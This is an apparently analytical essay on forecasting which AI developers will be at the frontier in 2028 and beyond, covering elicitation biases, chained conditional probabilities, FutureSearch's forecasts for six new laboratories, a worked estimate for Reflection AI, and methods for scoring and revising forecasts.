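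Forecasting which developers will be at the frontier in 2028 looks more like Tetlock's nuclear proliferation task than his border task. There are few serious candidates, they need years of preparation, and specialists know what that preparation looks like. A forecaster should therefore give some extra weight to people who know data centres and model training. The comparison is weaker over ten years, because new companies and political shocks matter more. It is also limited because Tetlock deliberately chose slow-moving variables, and the ranking of AI developers has changed much faster than the list of nuclear powers.

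The workshop's policy experts gave a government project 40 percent, and the forecasters gave it 28 percent. People often suspect specialists of exaggerating the importance of their own subject, which would explain the gap. Tetlock and colleagues expected to find the same habit among proliferation specialists, but found that everybody overestimated proliferation and specialists did so less. So it would be a mistake to discard the experts' 40 percent just because they are experts on government. Averaging the two groups' estimates, as the workshop organisers did, is a sensible compromise.

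### How elicitation fails

Averaging many forecasts cancels random errors but not shared ones, and most people who forecast AI read the same press. A hundred people who relied on the leaked $70 billion figure for OpenAI's revenue would all have made the same mistake. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* of them is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. If *ρ* were 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, the 136 people who forecast a Chinese frontier laboratory would be equivalent to about two independent forecasters. A panel should therefore include people with different sources, such as a chip buyer, a recruiter and a reader of Chinese technical papers, even if none of them is a famous forecaster.

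A developer's employees know how its next model is progressing, but they usually own shares whose value depends on what outsiders believe. Market operators try to keep such people out. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, a market displayed in a cryptocurrency wallet, forbids trading by anyone with material information that isn't public. In June 2026 it priced OpenAI at 51 percent, Meta at 28 and xAI at 23. If everybody obeyed the rule, those prices contained no inside knowledge. When collecting forecasts privately, it is better to ask insiders for facts that others can check, such as the date a data centre opens, and leave the probabilities to people without a stake.

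Poorly written rules or overlooked assumptions can waste good forecasts. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked on Metaculus whether there would be a frontier open-source AI at the start of each year. The question resolved as "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, but the 2026 entry was annulled, so the people who had forecast it learned nothing about their accuracy. At the government workshop, several participants didn't realise they were supposed to assume a government-led project when they estimated the chance of military control, so their early answers were useless. The facilitator could correct this because everybody was in the same meeting, but nobody would have noticed the mistake in a survey.

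Any number that people see before they answer can pull their estimates towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The workshop participants saw the interactive tool's 59 percent and one another's forecasts in the same phase. Eight of them then raised their forecasts, and there is no way to tell how much they had learned from history and how much they had anchored on a large number. Organisers could test this by showing the data to a random half of the panel. People also anchor on their own first answer. If they give a developer 50 percent for 2028, they may give it 60 percent for 2036 without thinking much about the extra eight years. Asking half the panel about 2036 first would reveal this.

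The response scale can also distort forecasts. Tetlock's respondents could choose only multiples of 10 percent and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. On that scale, ten obscure laboratories that each had a 4 percent chance of reaching the frontier would all get zero. Together they should add 0.4 to the expected number of frontier developers, and if their chances are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster who cares about overlooked developers should let people answer 1 or 2 percent.

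## Combining the evidence into a probability

A forecaster has to combine the evidence about a developer's compute, intent, customers and possible secrets into one probability. It helps to start from the base rate for similar developers, then split the event into a short chain of conditions and multiply their probabilities. The forecaster adjusts the product for investment that outsiders can't see and compares the result with the base rate. If the two are far apart, the forecaster should be able to explain why.

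For an independent laboratory, the chain can have four links: funding holds, intent holds, compute and staff suffice, and the model succeeds. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. With a vertical bar for "given", the formula is:

P(frontier) = P(funding) × P(intent | funding) × P(compute and staff | funding, intent) × P(success | all three)

The factors are multiplied because a developer needs all of them. If a forecaster gives Oracle a 90 percent chance of having the means to train a frontier model and a 2 percent chance of wanting to, averaging the two gives 46 percent, which is far too high for a company so unlikely to try. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent. Compute and skill can partly replace each other, though, so they belong in a single factor.

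### The objection to long chains

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver described "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 2 percent chance, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016). A 50 percent chance of surviving each stage gives 1.6 percent overall. Trump won the nomination, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this style of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* defines it as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. The objection is that this method can make almost any event look unlikely.

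By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. On Silver's figures he should then have had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75 percent. A candidate who survives four such stages is probably stronger than expected, so Silver should have given the last two high probabilities from the start. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's rule for avoiding this error, which is to estimate each stage's probability by imagining a world in which every earlier stage has been passed.

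Forecasters of AI developers can make the same mistake, and they can also use too many stages. People are reluctant to give any stage more than about 95 percent, but ten stages at 95 percent would give OpenAI a 60 percent chance of being at the frontier in December 2028, which is far too low. A developer may also be able to reach the frontier without passing every stage. A chain that began with "raises a billion dollars from investors" would have ruled out DeepSeek.

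Yudkowsky advises against reasoning in stages at all, which goes too far. The formula is a theorem of probability, so any error must lie in the numbers put into it. Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. Arbital allows that Silver may have been right to start with a low figure. A forecaster can also inflate an estimate by listing many routes to success. Six routes with a 10 percent chance each, treated as independent, give a 47 percent chance that at least one works.

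Four or five links in the chain are usually enough. The forecaster should also guess the overall probability directly before multiplying, and re-examine the chain if the guess and the product differ.

### Chances that build up over years

If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it never happens in *T* periods is (1 − *f*)^*T*, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, which comes to 63.4 percent over a century. Some people instead add the yearly figures and get 100 percent, or average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is 1 percent.

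Tetlock and colleagues applied the formula to their forecasters' five-year answers and compared the results with the same people's answers for 10 and 25 years. The answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. Most people who had given at least 10 percent for five years gave probabilities that were too low for the longer periods, probably because they stayed close to their first answer. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the formula. The formula itself could be at fault, since the real risk of border changes may rise and fall over time, but Tetlock and colleagues reject that explanation for 1997 to 2022.

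The assumption of a constant annual rate is the formula's weak point for AI developers. Suppose half of a group of new laboratories have a 20 percent chance of reaching the frontier each year and the others have none. The average is 10 percent a year, and applying the formula to that average gives 65 percent over ten years. The correct figure is 45 percent, because more time doesn't raise the chances of the laboratories that have none. Each year without success is some evidence that a laboratory is in that half.

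A forecast also has to allow for laboratories giving up. A laboratory with a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the frontier has a 65 percent chance over ten years if it never stops trying. If it also has a 15 percent chance each year of stopping, which is about the rate among the start-ups that came near the frontier and then dropped out, its ten-year chance falls to 40 percent. This is the chance of reaching the frontier at some point, so forecasting who will be there in December 2036 also requires multiplying by the chance of staying.

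### Six new laboratories

FutureSearch asked the same four questions about each of six new laboratories. The table gives its median forecasts as of November 2026, with 10th to 90th percentile ranges in brackets. The last column is calculated from the dates. "Senior hires" means former senior staff of the three leading developers.

| Laboratory | Compute, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | Total capital raised, end of 2028 | Senior hires, August 2027 | First frontier model | Chance by end of 2030 |
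|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | $12.5bn ($8bn–34bn) | 3 (2–7) | April 2031 (Nov 2027–July 2039) | 46% |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | $7.6bn ($3bn–18bn) | 14 (2–31) | October 2031 (June 2028–never) | 40% |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | $8.8bn ($2bn–25bn) | 6 (3–12) | January 2032 (July 2028–June 2041) | 38% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | $4.5bn ($1.1bn–15bn) | 7 (4–14) | October 2036 (Aug 2029–never) | 17% |
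| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | $6.5bn ($0.8bn–30bn) | 12 (6–26) | January 2038 (June 2029–never) | 17% |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | $2.6bn ($1bn–9bn) | 2 (0–5) | June 2039 (Sept 2030–never) | 11% |

AI agents produce these forecasts by researching each question on the web, according to FutureSearch's manual, *Forecast*. The system returns percentiles, which can include "never" when the question asks for a date. A final stage adjusts each answer to fit patterns learned from thousands of other forecasts. FutureSearch charges $2 to $5 for a thorough forecast, so its published examples are also advertising.

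FutureSearch has some evidence of skill, but over much shorter periods. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), it reports that its program ranked first of 163 bots in Metaculus' summer tournament, but acknowledges that professional forecasters had beaten every bot in earlier seasons. The tests in that paper cover forecasts 30 and 60 days ahead. None of the six dates for a first frontier model has resolved, and most won't for years.

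The forecast dates have already moved a lot. In August, FutureSearch's explanation for Safe Superintelligence gave a median in early 2029, about two years earlier than the current one. In its October explanations, FutureSearch mentions a rumoured model release that didn't happen and a general adjustment for the difficulty of catching up with the leaders. Discovery Loop's capital range is also out of date, because its first funding round of $1.2 billion already exceeds the bottom of the range.

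The compute and date columns are hard to reconcile. A follower in 2028 needs about a million H100-equivalents, or 0.55 gigawatts at the efficiency Dean expected, and only Thinking Machines' median is above that. Yet Safe Superintelligence, with a third of the compute, has the earliest date. FutureSearch presumably thinks Safe Superintelligence's staff will use the chips better, although it expects the company to have only three senior hires by August 2027.

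### Do the forecasts fit together?

The last column assumes that probability rises evenly between the 10th and 50th percentile dates. For Safe Superintelligence, those dates are 41 months apart and the end of 2030 falls 37 months after the first, so its chance by then is 10 + 40 × 37/41, or 46 percent. The assumption can be checked for Reflection because FutureSearch also gives a 25th percentile date, September 2029, and a straight line between the 10th and 50th percentiles reaches 25 percent in the same month.

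If the six laboratories' chances were independent, the chance that all of them fail by the end of 2030 would be 0.54 × 0.60 × 0.62 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.89, or 12 percent, leaving an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But FutureSearch calls the laboratories' chances of competing for artificial general intelligence "obviously low" and predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious.

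This is partly because the laboratories' chances are not independent. FutureSearch argues that investors in these companies are betting that AI progress will slow down, and a slowdown would help all six at once. Nvidia has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Ineffable and is supplying Thinking Machines, so a change of plan at Nvidia could hurt all four. Suppose there is an even chance of a slowdown. If it happens, the three best-placed laboratories have chances of 70 to 80 percent and the others 21 to 32 percent. If it doesn't, none has more than a 12 percent chance. Each laboratory's overall chance is the same as in the table, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 88 to 64 percent.

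Even if the companies' outcomes are correlated, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot be below 46 percent, which is Safe Superintelligence's chance alone. So the rest of the explanation must lie in what FutureSearch counts as success or in the forecasts themselves.

FutureSearch's rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a top-five place on the Artificial Analysis index counts "at any snapshot", which could be a single day. Fifth place for a day in 2030 would not make a laboratory a serious rival to Anthropic, so FutureSearch could be right both that a newcomer will probably meet the rule and that none will matter much. Its work also points to superhuman AI in about 2031, so several of the medians fall around when it expects the contest to be over.

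The rule is also harder to meet than it sounds, because the index has only five such places and lists the same model several times at different effort settings. In November, FutureSearch (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 held three of the five. Tenth place required 55.3 points, and Meta (50.1), Moonshot (46.5) and SpaceXAI (35.5) all scored below that. A newcomer has to pass these companies as well as the leaders. A forecaster who considers each laboratory separately can easily forget whose place it would take.

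Two of FutureSearch's other forecasts suggest that the early dates are too optimistic. FutureSearch gives Thinking Machines a 5 percent chance of a model in the top *ten* before 2028, so its chance of a top-five model by then is at most 5 percent. To match the table, that chance would have to at least double in the first half of 2028. This is possible, since Thinking Machines may have a gigawatt of new chips by then, but it would be a steep increase.

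The Reflection forecasts are harder to reconcile. FutureSearch (2026) gives Reflection an 11 percent chance of having the best open-weight model at some point before 2028. Reaching the top five is much harder. Reflection releases its models' parameters, so any top-five model of its own would almost certainly be the best open-weight model too, and in October fifth place was about 8 points above the best open-weight model. Yet the table gives Reflection a 10 percent chance of reaching the top five by June 2028, only six months after the other forecast's deadline.

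The base rate supports the same conclusion. In its first two years, a recent start-up has perhaps a 20 to 25 percent chance of coming within a year of the best, and reaching the top five is harder. Halving all six chances for the end of 2030 seems reasonable. The chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is then 61 percent if their outcomes are independent, and about 50 percent under the assumptions about a slowdown.

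### Working through one laboratory

Reflection AI is a good laboratory to apply the chain to, because it has published a model and a fair amount is known about its finances. The forecast is the probability that Reflection meets the one-year-lag criterion on 31 December 2028, by matching the best model released by the end of 2027. The probabilities are illustrative judgements. The estimate starts from a base rate of 20 percent, which is at the low end for recent start-ups because Reflection has already missed the two-year mark.

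Reflection's funding has an estimated 60 percent chance of holding. The company has raised about $4.6 billion. It pays SpaceX $150 million a month for compute and has signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius. Using a million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about another $4.8 billion, so Reflection will have to raise more. FutureSearch (2026) found no disclosed revenue from Reflection's models. Access to its first large model, Beam 1.0, is still free, and other companies can host the model without paying. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, which would cover 12 days of the SpaceX payments. Investors put in about $2.5 billion in March, but FutureSearch warns that they may not invest again if the first major model disappoints.

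Given funding, the probability that the company will still intend to build frontier models is 75 percent. The founders want to build them, so the main risk is a sale. In October, news outlets reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more or to buy the company. The talks had not led to a completed deal, according to Turing Post, a technology newsletter.

If Reflection has both the money and the will to use it, the chance that its compute and staff will suffice is 40 percent. The table's range for Reflection's compute implies a chance of a little over 10 percent that it will have 0.55 gigawatts at the end of 2028. If better algorithms arrive quickly, 0.3 gigawatts would be enough, and the chance of having that much is around 27 percent. This estimate uses a middle figure of 18 percent. Reflection would hardly have so much compute without both money and will, and the chance of having both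 is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. The conditional probability is therefore 0.18 / 0.45, or 40 percent. Reflection has about 230 employees and is hiring quickly, so staff are less of a constraint.

*The model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding if all three conditions hold.* Beam 1.0 scored 24 points below fifth place on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection trained it with much less compute than this step assumes, but even companies with plenty of compute have produced disappointing models.

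The product is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9 percent. A forecaster who failed to condition would have used 18 percent for compute instead of 40 percent and got 4 percent. Also lowering the intent estimate, to allow for the chance that the money runs out, would bring the result below 3 percent. Critics of long chains describe this error, which here cuts the probability by about two-thirds.

Hidden investment adds little in this case. If there is a 10 percent chance that Reflection has a large unreported compute deal, and such a deal would double the compute probability, the total rises from 9 to 10 percent. A company that publishes its models and rents from well-known suppliers is unlikely to be hiding much more.

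The result is half the base rate. Reflection's weak first model and the rising cost of catching up explain some of the difference, but other start-ups counted in the base rate also had weak first models. A forecaster might settle on 12 percent. FutureSearch's dates imply a 16 percent chance of a top-five place by the end of 2028, which is another sign that the dates are somewhat early.

### Which inputs and which news matter

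Because the steps are multiplied together, raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. The step with the widest range relative to its size therefore matters most. The next table varies one step at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Step | Central value | Plausible range | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding holds | 60% | 40–85% | 6.0–12.8% |
| Intent holds | 75% | 55–90% | 6.6–10.8% |
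| Compute and staff suffice | 40% | 20–60% | 4.5–13.5% |
| The model succeeds | 50% | 30–70% | 5.4–12.6% |

The probability estimate for Reflection depends most on compute, so a forecaster with limited time would do best to study its contracts. For Microsoft, intent would matter most, since the company has plenty of chips.

Important news usually affects several steps at once. If Reflection signed a binding contract for half a gigawatt in 2028, its compute probability might rise from 40 to 80 percent, which alone would raise the total to 18 percent. But a supplier probably wouldn't sign unless it believed Reflection had the money, and Reflection probably wouldn't sign unless it meant to train something. Raising funding to 80 percent and intent to 85 percent as well brings the total to 27 percent. If SpaceX ended its lease with Reflection, which either side can do with 90 days' notice, compute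 might fall to 20 percent and funding to 50 percent, leaving a total of about 4 percent.

FutureSearch points out that if Nvidia absorbed Reflection, later models might appear under Nvidia's name. In that case, the forecaster should cut Reflection's probability to almost zero and add Nvidia as a candidate, probably with a higher estimate than Reflection had before, because Nvidia has no trouble getting chips.

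The score of Reflection's next model will also matter. The Information has reported a plan for a larger version in early 2027. If it scores within a few points of the best Chinese models, the probability of the last step should be 60 or 65 percent. Higher valuations and memoranda of understanding should count for much less. Reflection has several memoranda, including one for a 250-megawatt data centre in South Korea, but FutureSearch notes that none of them includes a price.

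### Scoring the forecasts

In December 2028, the forecaster can give each probability a Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose the forecasts were 95 percent for OpenAI, 85 for Meta, 50 for Moonshot, 15 for Safe Superintelligence and 12 for Reflection, and only OpenAI and Meta qualify. The five scores are 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.25, 0.0225 and 0.0144, which average 0.062. Giving every company 40 percent, the share that actually qualified, would have averaged 0.24.

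Moonshot contributes four-fifths of the total because it was the only hard case. A forecaster could improve the average without any skill, lowering it to 0.013, by adding 20 hopeless laboratories at 1 percent each if all of them failed. A more honest method is to choose the list before forecasting and report the doubtful cases separately.

Brier scores also barely distinguish between very small probabilities. If a laboratory that nobody had heard of reaches the frontier, a forecaster who gave it 1 percent scores 0.98, and one who gave it 5 percent scores 0.90, which is hardly better. The logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 3.0. A forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinitely bad score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule when missing a rare event would be much worse than a false alarm,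 as it would be for a safety researcher worried about overlooked developers.

Ten developers are too few to show who forecasts well. FutureSearch compared its program with the best rival system on 1,810 questions and found a difference of 0.010, with an uncertainty of about 0.003 either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with ten questions it would be around 0.04, which would hide all but very large differences in skill.

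Forecasters can find out sooner how accurate they are by adding questions that resolve within months. FutureSearch's median date for Reflection's first large model was 25 January 2027, with an 80 percent interval from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. The model came out on 16 October 2026, at the early edge of the interval. One case is weak evidence, but a forecaster whose outcomes keep landing at the edges has set intervals that are too narrow or in the wrong place.

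### When to revise

Silver's forecast shows the harm in revising slowly. He raised his estimate of Trump's chances from 2 to about 5 percent within a month, and in the autumn he still put them at "considerably" less than 20 percent, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. The following spring he wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". The neuroscientist Sam Wang argued in Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that people could have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. By then, Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, had committed itself to the six stages.

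A full review every three months suits a two-year forecast of AI developers, since companies' results and large funding rounds tend to come about that often. Between reviews, the forecaster should recalculate only when an event would change one of the steps, such as a signed contract, a takeover, a founder's departure or a new model's first score. Writing these triggers down in advance, with a rough idea of how far each would move the probability, avoids arguments later. For a ten-year forecast, one review a year is probably enough.

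The forecast should also change when no news arrives. In August, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) put the chance that the company would release or announce anything that year at 38 percent, after an investor said on a podcast that a launch was coming. When no launch followed, the figure dropped to 8 percent. If the company stays silent until the end of December, the August forecast will score 0.144 and the later one 0.006. To score the whole sequence fairly, the forecaster can weight each score by how long its forecast stood. With two months at 38 percent and three at 8 percent, the average score is 0.062.

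Revisions should be hard to predict. A forecaster who expects to lower Reflection's probability next quarter has a reason to lower it today. If most revisions over a year go in the same direction, the forecaster has been reacting too slowly. If the probability swings back and forth without news, it is mostly noise, and the base rate deserves more weight.
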